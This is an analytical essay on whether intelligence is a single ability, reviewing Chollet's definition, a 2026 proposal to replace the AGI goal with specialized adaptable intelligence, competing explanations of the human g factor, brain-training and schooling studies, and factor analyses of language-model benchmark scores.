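In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the tasks. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. Skill is only the product of intelligence, so Deep Blue's victories at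 chess would be almost no evidence that it was intelligent.

This definition suits a mixed view, in which one ability to learn produces many skills but each skill needs its own experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) goes further and concludes that a more intelligent system is also more generally intelligent, because it can acquire a broader range of skills. That doesn't follow, because a system could become twice as efficient at learning board games while learning languages as slowly as before, and its average efficiency would still rise. The definition therefore leaves open whether there is one ability to learn or several, a question much like the original one about skills.

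### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors turned his objection into a proposal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that the field should stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They want a definition of the goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they think that every popular definition fails at least one of these tests:

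- Universal intelligence isn't feasible, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.
- Definitions based on human abilities, such as matching a well-educated adult, aren't consistent, because human abilities aren't general. Chollet's definition fails for the same reason, since he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.
- OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, isn't measurable, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

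The first criticism is weak because Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't count every task equally; a finite number of environments get almost all the weight. The formula also gives a sliding scale, so a machine can raise its score without coming close to the maximum. The second criticism is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate that complaint and answer that a misleading name for a whole field's goal can misdirect its research, for example toward merely copying people.

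They argue that specialists do better than generalists when resources are limited. Organisms that adapt to one niche often do worse in others, and companies that fall short of their competitors disappear. In machine learning, training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, achieved its breakthrough by concentrating on that one problem. They conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

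They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem here, but it doesn't apply to a choice between two particular tasks. In the weather table, "same" beats "opposite" both when it rains every day and when it never rains. One learner can likewise be better at both proteins and laundry, and worse only at problems that no one will ever have. The case for specialists therefore depends on how much tasks interfere with one another in practice. LeCun doesn't seem certain about this. In a 2026 conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said that the models that work well for proteins are really specialized, but that there is a hope of more generic ones.

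They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a new goal. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns something new. They leave open what counts as useful.

They doubt that language models are the best route, partly because small errors add up as a model writes. If each word has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 words are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. But this calculation assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has since translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which would be hopeless if it couldn't correct them.

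### What is left to disagree about

No one in this debate thinks that people are general in the sense of being good at every conceivable problem. But LeCun himself proposes a machine that would be general in a weaker sense, able to learn most of what people find useful. He told the AI Podcast that people are general with respect to "all the things that we can apprehend", which is most of what Hassabis needs for his argument.

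They still differ over how far human learning extends. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. But comparing people with computers at chess shows how well people play, not how many things they can learn. A decathlete would lose to a specialist in nearly every event, but that doesn't make the decathlete specialized. Aircraft design is also hard to fit into the range of tasks people evolved to address, unless that range is so wide that calling it specialized means little.

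For self-improving AI, the important question is whether learning is a single ability. Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that it isn't. They describe the brain as a system of systems, and they expect fast learning to require a variety of models. But a machine that specialized in learning could still be unitary in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, which is that one improvement speeds up its learning in every field. Suppose it needs a thousand hours of computing to master any new field, and after mastering AI research it discovers how to learn twice as fast. If the discovery applies to all learning, medicine and law now take 500 hours each, even if the machine builds a narrow specialist for each. They still take a thousand if the discovery applies only to subjects that resemble programming.

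Even in the first case, some fields would lag. According to Genewein and colleagues, one limit on any superintelligence is that some experiments cannot be simulated precisely enough. Many medical trials are of this kind. A better learner might need fewer trials, but it would still have to wait for each patient to recover.

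## The human g factor and its rival explanations

Charles Spearman compared school test results with estimates of intelligence and concluded in 1904 that every mental test measures both a general factor (g), which it shares with all other tests, and a specific factor (s) of its own. A vocabulary test, for example, would measure g plus something specific to vocabulary.

Spearman's theory soon proved too simple, because some groups of tests have more in common than g can explain. Louis Thurstone developed a form of factor analysis that replaced g with several "primary mental abilities", including reasoning, number skills, spatial visualization and memory. For a time g seemed to have disappeared, but Jensen explains in *General Intelligence Factor* that Thurstone's method could not have found g even if it was there. Thurstone later showed that the primary abilities correlate with one another,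 and that a factor analysis of those correlations yields g.

John Carroll combined both findings in 1993, after analyzing more than 460 sets of test data. He arranged human abilities in a hierarchy, with many narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they have built up through learning.

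The share of variation in test scores that g accounts for depends on the tests and the method. Krakauer says the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent in people. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of about 25 to 50 percent for the g factor. In that paper's own data, from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the first principal component of seven tests accounted for 35.8 percent of the variation, while g accounted for 26.5 percent in a factor analysis. Even at the highest of these figures, 60 percent, g leaves 40 percent of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

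Still, g barely changes with the choice of tests. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the g factors from different sets of tests and found them almost identical. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) puts the correlation at 0.99. This fits Spearman's view that g does not depend on the subject matter of the tests, provided they are varied and demanding enough. A natural explanation is that all the tests measure one real thing, but there are at least three others.

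### A single capacity

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that people can apply to any task. Later psychologists proposed more concrete candidates, such as the speed of mental processing, the capacity of working memory (which holds information in mind while a person uses it), and the size or efficiency of the brain. On each of these accounts, people who have more of the proposed quantity do better at every task that depends on it.

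Several of the proposed causes correlate with g, but van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that researchers haven't generally accepted any of them as the single cause. Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, also acknowledged that there was no accepted theory of what it is.

### Thomson's pool of small elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains a huge number of small elements and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same elements.

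Suppose there are N elements, and that having a good one tells you nothing about how good a person's other elements are. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Let each element have a variance of 1 across people (variance measures how widely values are spread).

1. Test i draws a random fraction p_i of the elements. It therefore uses p_i × N of them, and its scores have a variance of p_i × N, because the variances of independent elements add up.
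2. Test j separately draws a fraction p_j. On average, the two tests share p_i × p_j × N elements. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so this is also their covariance.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Here that is (p_i × p_j × N) / √(p_i × N × p_j × N), which simplifies to √(p_i × p_j).

For example, if there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements and correlate at 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would explain 55 percent of the variance, well within the usual range for people.

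A single general factor would produce exactly the same result. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and √(p_i × p_j) is the product of √p_i and √p_j. The table below applies this to four tests that use different fractions of the elements.

| | Fraction used | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
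| Test B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Test C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Test D | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

One factor accounts for every correlation in the table, although the model contains only independent elements. The factor corresponds to the total of all N elements, and a test's loading is its correlation with that total. So in Thomson's model, g measures how good a person's elements are on average. This would explain why g predicts performance on new tests, which draw on the same pool. It would also explain Johnson's result, since any large and varied set of tests would lead to the same total.

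If Thomson was right, improving one element in a thousand would hardly change g. Raising g would take many small improvements, or something like better nutrition that affects many elements at once.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections to this model, which they credit to Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Tests with high loadings should be the ones that use many elements, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too.
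- Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly. Repeating digits forward and repeating them backward, which seem closely related, correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Damage to a pool that every test draws on should weaken all abilities.

These are good objections to the assumption that tests draw their elements at random, but they are weaker against the general idea of shared elements. A test with narrow content can still use many mental elements, and elements that work together may be close together in the brain, where one injury can destroy them all.

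### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism, and compare the mind to a lake. Suppose lakes with clean water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. A factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but ecologists would expect the parts of each lake to affect one another rather than look for a single substance behind the factor.

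Mental abilities may do the same as a child grows up. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues adapted an equation that biologists use for interacting species:

dx_i/dt = a_i × x_i × (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i × Σ (M_ij × x_j × x_i / K_i), summed over every other ability j

- x_i is the level of ability i, and dx_i/dt is how fast it is growing.
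- a_i sets the speed of growth.
- K_i is the level that the ability would reach alone, given the biological resources behind it.
- M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first half of the equation describes an ability that grows quickly and then levels off at its limit, K_i. The second half adds the contribution of the other abilities. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ (M_ij × x_j), so each ability ends up above K_i by an amount that depends on all the others.

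In their main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each. They drew every K independently, with an average of 3, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have high limits for the others. They set every M to 0.05. The final abilities still correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fit the scores well.

This can be checked by hand. Each ability gets help from the 15 others, so for an average person x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times what the ability would reach alone. For a particular person, solving all 16 equations together gives x_i = (K_i + 0.2 × T) / 1.05, where T is the total of that person's 16 limits. The abilities correlate because T contributes to all of them, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.51.

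If one ability's limit rises by 1, the same formula gives a rise of 1.14 in that ability and 0.19 in each of the other 15. The gains add up to 4, and most of them go to abilities whose own limits haven't changed. So even if intelligence is made of many separate abilities, improving one can improve them all.

The model has a counterpart to Yudkowsky's k, equal here to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. Each unit of gain brings 0.75 units of further gain in the other abilities, those bring 0.75 times as much again, and the total comes to 4 units, including the first. If every M were larger than 1/15, k would exceed 1 and the abilities would grow forever. Van der Maas and colleagues rule out such values as unrealistic for people, whose abilities level off.

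Mutualism can also produce a hierarchy like Carroll's. When van der Maas and colleagues divided the abilities into four groups, with an M of 0.08 within each group and 0.02 between groups, they got four group factors with a general factor above them. Mutualism could explain why, in 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at age 18. In the model, a young child's scores depend mostly on how fast each ability starts growing, and that early speed has no effect on where the ability levels off. A defender of a single capacity could reply that tests for babies measure different things from later tests.

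The theory's main weakness is that the values of M are guesses. Van der Maas and colleagues call the 0.05 in their main simulation arbitrary, and they say the most debatable assumption is that every M has the same value. They cite examples of abilities that help each other, but confirming the theory would require measuring how much a gain in one ability raises the others.

### Overlapping processes

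In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which updates Thomson's idea using research on working memory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, under this theory, each test question requires several mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of content, such as words or shapes, while others are general, such as keeping attention on the task. But under the theory, no single process is necessary for every question on every test, so there is no general ability.

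According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Thomson thought that tests draw on all elements of the mind equally, whereas Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory holds that tests use general processes much more often than specific ones. This answers one objection to Thomson, because a test with very narrow content can still put heavy demands on attention and so have a high g loading.

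According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory holds that a person can make up for a weak specific process with another from the same domain, but cannot make up for a weak general process. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to remember a rule and resist a tempting wrong answer. If they manage the first 90 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, and the two are independent, they will solve 45 percent of such puzzles. A perfect memory would raise this only to 50 percent, but resisting the wrong answer 90 percent of the time would raise it to 81 percent.

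Process overlap theory therefore falls between the unitary and bundle views. It implies that there may be a few bottlenecks rather than a single capacity, and that widening any one of them would improve performance on many tasks. The close relation between working memory and g gives the theory some support. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports an average correlation of 0.72 between the two. But we would also expect a high correlation if working memory were itself the single capacity behind g.

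### What genes and brain injuries can add

Thomson's model and some versions of mutualism produce the same correlations between test scores as a single factor does, so more scores of the usual kind won't show which explanation is right. Because the explanations involve different causes, the most useful evidence comes from studying things that affect mental abilities, such as genes and injuries.

De la Fuente and colleagues looked for genetic evidence of g using seven tests, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. They estimated the genetic correlation between each pair of tests, which measures how much the same DNA variants influence both. All these correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.53, more than twice the average of 0.23 for correlations between the scores themselves. So genes that help with one kind of test usually help with others.

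A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variation in the tests on average, but the share ranged from 9 percent for reaction time to 95 percent for a trail-making test, which measures how well people plan and switch between tasks. The low figure for reaction time counts against the theory that g is simply mental speed, although the share was 69 percent for a test of quickly matching symbols to digits, which also depends on speed.

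De la Fuente and colleagues also found 30 individual stretches of DNA with a significant link to g. Another 21 affected the tests in a pattern g couldn't explain, as did three of the original 30. A follow-up, *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, identified 76 genes whose activity seems to affect all seven abilities and 62 that affect individual abilities without going through g.

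Procopio and colleagues added five tests of reading and language, for a total of 12. Across all 12, g accounted for 47 percent of the genetic variation, and the other 53 percent was specific to individual tests. When they removed g statistically, the average genetic correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.07. This drop isn't independent evidence of a common cause, because removing what the tests share will leave little shared variation, whatever its source.

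These results rule out the most extreme bundle view, in which every ability has its own biology, but they don't show which of the four explanations is right. A gene that affects how neurons develop could improve a single general capacity, thousands of Thomson's elements, or a few overlapping processes. Under mutualism, even a gene that affects just one ability would eventually help the others.

How a gene's effects are spread across abilities could be more informative. In the mutualism simulation, a gene that raised one ability's limit would help that ability six times as much as any other. A gene that acts through a general capacity should affect each test in proportion to that test's loading on g. Most of the 30 stretches of DNA linked to g are consistent with the second pattern. This is only modest evidence for something widely shared, because each real test uses many processes, which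 could hide an uneven effect.

In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied 473 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain, giving each up to 23 tests. Low g was associated with damage to several regions in the left hemisphere and to the white matter, the long fibers that connect brain regions. The maps of damage linked to specific abilities, such as language and memory, overlapped a good deal at first, but became significantly more distinct once Sozer and colleagues removed the part of each ability that was due to g.

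*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022) points to a different part of the brain. It compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on a single test of reasoning about visual patterns. Only patients with damage to the frontal lobes did worse, and those with damage to the right frontal lobe did worst. Perhaps the results differ because many of the tests that Sozer and colleagues used involve words, which most people process mainly on the left. But if g were a single capacity in a single place, damage to that place should lower scores on both sets of tests.

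The damage to white matter suggests that g may depend partly on communication between brain regions. That fits process overlap theory quite well, since injured connections would disrupt any task that needs several processes to work together. It would also fit a single capacity spread across the brain. The injuries do clearly show that people have specific abilities as well as whatever g is, because damage in different places impairs different abilities even after g is accounted for.

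### General factors in animals

If g came from something unique to humans, such as language or schooling, other animals shouldn't have it. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies that each tested animals of one species on several mental tasks. The evidence for a general factor is best in mice, where it usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation in performance on tasks such as finding a way through a maze, telling odors apart and learning to avoid danger.

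| Animals | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice (largest sample) | 241 | General factor, 38 percent of variation |
| Mice (smallest sample) | 21 | General factor, 43 percent |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | General factor, 48 percent |
| Chimpanzees, 15 tasks | 106 | Two factors, no clear general factor |
| Chimpanzees, 13 tasks | 99 | General factor, about half heritable |
| Border collies | 68 | General factor, 17 percent |
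| New Zealand robins | 16 | General factor, 34 percent |

The mouse studies also rule out some uninteresting explanations of the general factor. In one study of 43 mice, it had little to do with fear, general activity, or how well the animals could see and move. Other studies linked it to working memory and attention, much as in people.

But these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' abilities and found an average of only 0.185, which it described as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. This low average is compatible with the percentages above. If six tasks all correlate with each other at 0.185, the first component accounts for 32 percent of the variance, and it would still account for 17 percent if the tasks were unrelated. In a sample of only 16 birds,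 chance could easily produce a share as large as the robins'.

The chimpanzee results are also mixed, perhaps partly because the studies used different tasks. The study that found no clear general factor in chimpanzees, or in 105 two-year-old children, included more tests of social skill. Human intelligence tests rarely measure social skill, so the human g might be weaker if they did.

A weak general factor seems fairly common in animals, where it can't depend on language or school, so purely cultural explanations of g are unlikely. The animal evidence doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, since mice also have many brain processes that could overlap or help one another develop. Burkart and colleagues point out that mutualism could also explain differences between species, because larger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to help one another develop.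 Researchers can do causal experiments on animals that they couldn't do on people, as Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) point out in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

A more basic limit of g is that it describes how people differ from one another, which may have little to do with how any one mind works. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make this criticism of Burkart and colleagues in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. They argue that g is a statistical abstraction, and that researchers can't use it to infer whether the processes in an animal's mind are general or specialized.

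A single factor can emerge from specialized skills, as a comparison with orchestras illustrates. Rich orchestras can hire better violinists, trumpeters and drummers than poor ones can. If judges scored each section of a hundred orchestras, the scores would correlate, and a single factor would describe much of the difference between orchestras. But every orchestra would still consist of specialists who couldn't play the other sections' parts.

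People could also differ along one dimension although each mind depends on thousands of parts. They can even have the same g for different reasons. In the mutualism model, one person may do well because of an exceptional memory, another because of exceptional language skills, and a third because they have no serious weaknesses.

People might share a general way of learning that doesn't show up in g because they all have it to the same degree. Factor analysis can detect only what varies. If all healthy people share the ability that lets them learn physics or sailing when chimpanzees can't, their test scores contain almost no information about it. So even if psychologists proved that g is only an average of many small elements, Yudkowsky could still be right that something general separates people from chimpanzees.

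An adult's specialized skills also don't show that those skills had separate origins. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which evolved for one purpose, from secondary modules, which an animal learns and practices until they become automatic. People didn't evolve to do algebra, for example, but with practice they can solve algebra problems as quickly and effortlessly as if by instinct. An adult mind may therefore look like a bundle of specialized skills even though one way of learning produced many of them.

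The same limit would apply to machines. Suppose an engineer made a thousand identical copies of a system that could learn any subject. They would all get the same scores, apart from luck, so a factor analysis would find no general factor. If the engineer then gave some copies more memory than others, and memory helped with every subject, a strong general factor would appear, even though each copy still learned in the same way.

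## Whether training one mental ability raises the others in people

Psychologists have tried to improve people's memory through training. Such experiments can help distinguish between explanations of g that predict the same correlations. If a single capacity underlies all the tests and training raises it, scores should also rise on tests that people never practiced, especially those with the highest g loadings. If people learn only the trained skill, their other scores should stay about the same.

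A correlation between two abilities is a poor guide to whether training one will raise the other. Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014), in *Is Working Memory Training Effective*, gave 156 third-graders about 17 half-hour sessions of memory training on a computer, while 126 others had their regular classroom activities. Children who did well on the training task also tended to do well on other memory tests and on school tests. The trained children became much better at the training task, but their gains on the other tests were very small and inconsistent.

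### The claim that memory training raises reasoning

Working memory is an obvious ability to train because it correlates closely with g. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a memory task called dual n-back had raised adults' fluid reasoning. In this task, a person watches a square change position while hearing a series of letters, and must notice when the current position or letter matches the one n steps earlier. The program makes the task harder as the person improves.

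Four groups trained about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, they then did better on reasoning tests than people who hadn't trained, and the training accounted for 7 percent of the variation in scores. People who trained for more days gained more.

The weak point was the use of a passive control group, which did nothing between the two rounds of tests. People who have spent weeks on a demanding program may expect to do better and so try harder in the second round. An active control group spends the same time on another activity, ideally one that is as demanding and seems as likely to help.

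Later experiments with active controls did not find the same benefit. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, one group of young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back and another did 20 sessions of an attention task. Both groups became much better at the task they practiced and were still better six months later, but neither improved more than an untrained third group on any other test, even of working memory. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* describes a six-week trial with a similar result. Scores on several reasoning tests rose, but they rose about as much in people who had not trained, probably because everyone was taking the tests for the second time.

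Some researchers argue that these averages hide the people for whom training works. In a later study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found better reasoning only among the half who had improved most at the memory task. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reports no such difference from the same split. Splitting the children this way can also mislead, since those who improved most may just have been more motivated. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, add that if the average effect is zero and some people really gain, the training must be making others worse, which is hard to believe.

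### Music, chess and brain training

Most experiments in this field are too small to settle much on their own. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues found a median of about 20 people per group. Experiments of that size can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, or more than 13 points on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group.

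Researchers therefore pool the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. In *Does Far Transfer Exist*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments in which children learned music, learned chess or trained their working memory. The table gives some of the average gains, in standard deviations.

| Training | What the tests measured | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
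| Music | Other mental and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | Other mental and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Memory, on untrained tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

On the IQ scale, the gain from music training falls from almost 4 points to less than half a point when the control group also does an activity. Chess training had a larger average gain, 0.34 standard deviations, but only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and its gain was 0.10 standard deviations. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. Sala and Gobet attribute this to smarter people being more likely to take up chess and to become good at it.

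The results for memory training also help distinguish between theories of g. If the training had raised a single capacity, tests with similar loadings should have improved by similar amounts. But the gain on other skills was only about a ninth of the gain on memory tasks, so most of the improvement must have been specific to memory. Mutualism is harder to rule out. In the simulation described earlier, each of the other abilities gained about a sixth as much as the one that was boosted. The same ratio here would give a gain of about 0.07 on other skills, well within the measured gain's margin of error (−0.05 to 0.15). Mutualism also describes growth over a whole childhood, whereas these programs last only weeks.

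Sala and colleagues later combined meta-analyses of children and adults, including studies of video games and games that involve exercise. Gobet and Sala report that the data covered 21,968 people. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations across all the studies, but 0.00 when they counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more often. The differences between types of training were no larger than chance would explain. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, pooled 50 studies of that commercial program and found almost no far transfer.

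Some researchers dispute these conclusions. Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, though Gobet and Sala object that Au's analysis mixed near with far transfer and counted some studies more than once. The question is more open for music. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalyzed Sala and Gobet's later data on music and found a significant gain of 0.23. They complain that the original analysis left out near transfer for the music groups but not for the active control groups. This complaint is reasonable because, if the control group takes language lessons and the test is about language, music training is being compared with direct practice.

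The overall pattern fits Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's 1901 theory that learning transfers between two tasks to the extent that they share elements. Chess masters, for example, know tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge doesn't help them with algebra.

### What a year of school does

Perhaps these programs are too short. Even the longest one in the 2008 experiment took only about eight hours, while a school year is closer to a thousand. *How much does education improve intelligence* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and concluded that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points.

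People who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate the benefit. The studies dealt with this in three ways:

- Some tested people in childhood or adolescence and again much later, and adjusted for the early score. An extra year of education went with a gain of 1.2 points.
- Others used reforms that made children stay in school longer, and found a gain of 2.1 points per year. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling, at different times in different places.
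- Others used the birthday cutoff for starting school. Children born just before and just after it are almost the same age but a grade apart, and the extra grade was worth 5.2 points.

The first estimate may be too high because early tests are imperfect. Among people with the same early score, those whom the test underrated tend to get more education and also do better later. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that correcting for this reduces the estimated benefit of higher education. The third estimate comes from children of about 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The gains were also much larger on tests of material taught in school (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8).

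The education reforms are probably the best evidence. Their benefits went beyond school knowledge, raising scores on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed by 2.3 points per extra year of schooling, and showed no sign of fading by age 71. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* gives a similar figure of about 2.4 points per year, based on genetic variants associated with longer education.

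Schooling therefore does what brain training apparently can't, but it might do so by teaching many separate skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether g itself had risen, because most of the studies looked at individual tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, addressed this question using 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70 they took ten tests. Ritchie and colleagues adjusted for the early score and compared three models:

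- Education raises g, which raises all the test scores.
- Education raises g and also gives some tests an extra boost.
- Education raises scores on particular tests without raising g.

The third model fit best. In that model, education improved scores on seven of the ten tests, with the largest effect on memory for stories. The other three tests all involved holding a sequence of digits, letters or positions in mind, so education seems to have had little effect on working memory.

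This is good evidence that the benefits of education are uneven, but it doesn't settle whether g rose. All three models fit the data fairly well. Ritchie and colleagues had only one early test, so they couldn't measure how much each person's g had changed. A rise in g might also have faded in the half century after these people left school. If the third model is right, though, school improves many scores because it teaches many things, as the bundle view predicts.

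### The rise in scores over the twentieth century

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise is easy to miss because publishers periodically rescale their tests to bring the average back to 100. A rise of 30 points would put an average person in the top 2 or 3 percent of a much earlier generation.

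Genes can't change nearly as fast as IQ scores have risen, so the main causes must be environmental. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) lists better nutrition early in life, medical care and schooling among the commonly suggested causes. The rise has since slowed in some countries and reversed in others, including Norway.

If the Flynn effect were purely a rise in g, each test score should have risen in proportion to its loading on g. Most studies have found that this didn't happen. The newest, *To g or Not to g* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026), used scores from 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, collected between 1957 and 1999. The general factor rose by 3.1 IQ points per decade, but scores on eight of the 11 tests changed by a different amount than their loadings predicted. Coding, a test in which children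 match symbols as quickly as they can, rose by 3.25 points per decade more than expected. Vocabulary rose by 3.25 points per decade less than expected, and when Giangrande and colleagues analyzed it separately, they found no significant rise. They describe the departures as small to moderate overall, but for these two tests they were as large as the rise in the general factor.

Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 people in Austria who took the same test between 2001 and 2018 to see whether scores in different areas had become less closely correlated. Scores rose in every area, and the correlations weakened slightly, but the weakening could be due to chance. Correlations can't show whether g rose, because they would stay the same if everyone gained ten points on every test.

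Some critics call the Flynn effect's gains "hollow" because they aren't larger on tests with higher g loadings. Giangrande and colleagues reply that the damage from iodine deficiency or a brain injury isn't larger on those tests either, and no one thinks that damage is unimportant. They are right that uneven gains can matter a great deal. But the Flynn effect is weak evidence that improving one ability improves the others, because nutrition, medicine and schooling all changed at once and could each have raised different scores.

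### A capacity can be general and still hard to raise

These studies suggest that people have few ways to raise a general capacity, but such a capacity could still exist. Height, for example, helps with both basketball and reaching high shelves, but no one has found an exercise that makes adults taller. Average height did rise considerably in many countries during the twentieth century, largely because of better nutrition and health.

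Sala and colleagues think that people who excel in several fields usually do so because their superior general ability helps them learn each field faster. The training studies are consistent with this, but they are evidence against the further idea that exercising general ability strengthens it, as lifting weights strengthens a muscle.

These studies also tested only what people can achieve through practice and instruction. Engineers can give an AI system a larger network or a better learning algorithm, and no experiment on people has made a comparable change. The human results are therefore more relevant to a machine that only practices AI research than to one that uses what it learns to redesign itself.

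## General factors in language-model benchmark scores

Language models are convenient subjects for factor analysis because there are thousands of them and their benchmark scores are public. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have looked for a general factor in those scores, much as Spearman did with schoolchildren's scores. They all found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, but they disagree about how many factors are needed to explain the scores and what the largest one measures.

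### From three factors to one

The earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analyzed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Burnell and colleagues found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of a text). Larger models tended to score higher on all three, but models with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling. The study concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

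This conclusion depends heavily on two closely related versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They scored more than 3 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor, while the next best model scored about 1 above. They account for 78 percent of the variation in reasoning scores. The same data could also support a general factor. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so they could share a general factor, as Thurstone's primary abilities did. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, which implies that the first principal component explains at least 58 percent of the variance, near the top of the usual range for people.

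Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reported a general factor in the test scores of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. This factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation across just over 20 tests. He got the same figure for 88 other models on ten language tests. He also split the leaderboard's tests at random into two sets of ten, repeating this 100 times, and the general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average. Wendy Johnson's comparison of human test batteries had given a similar result.

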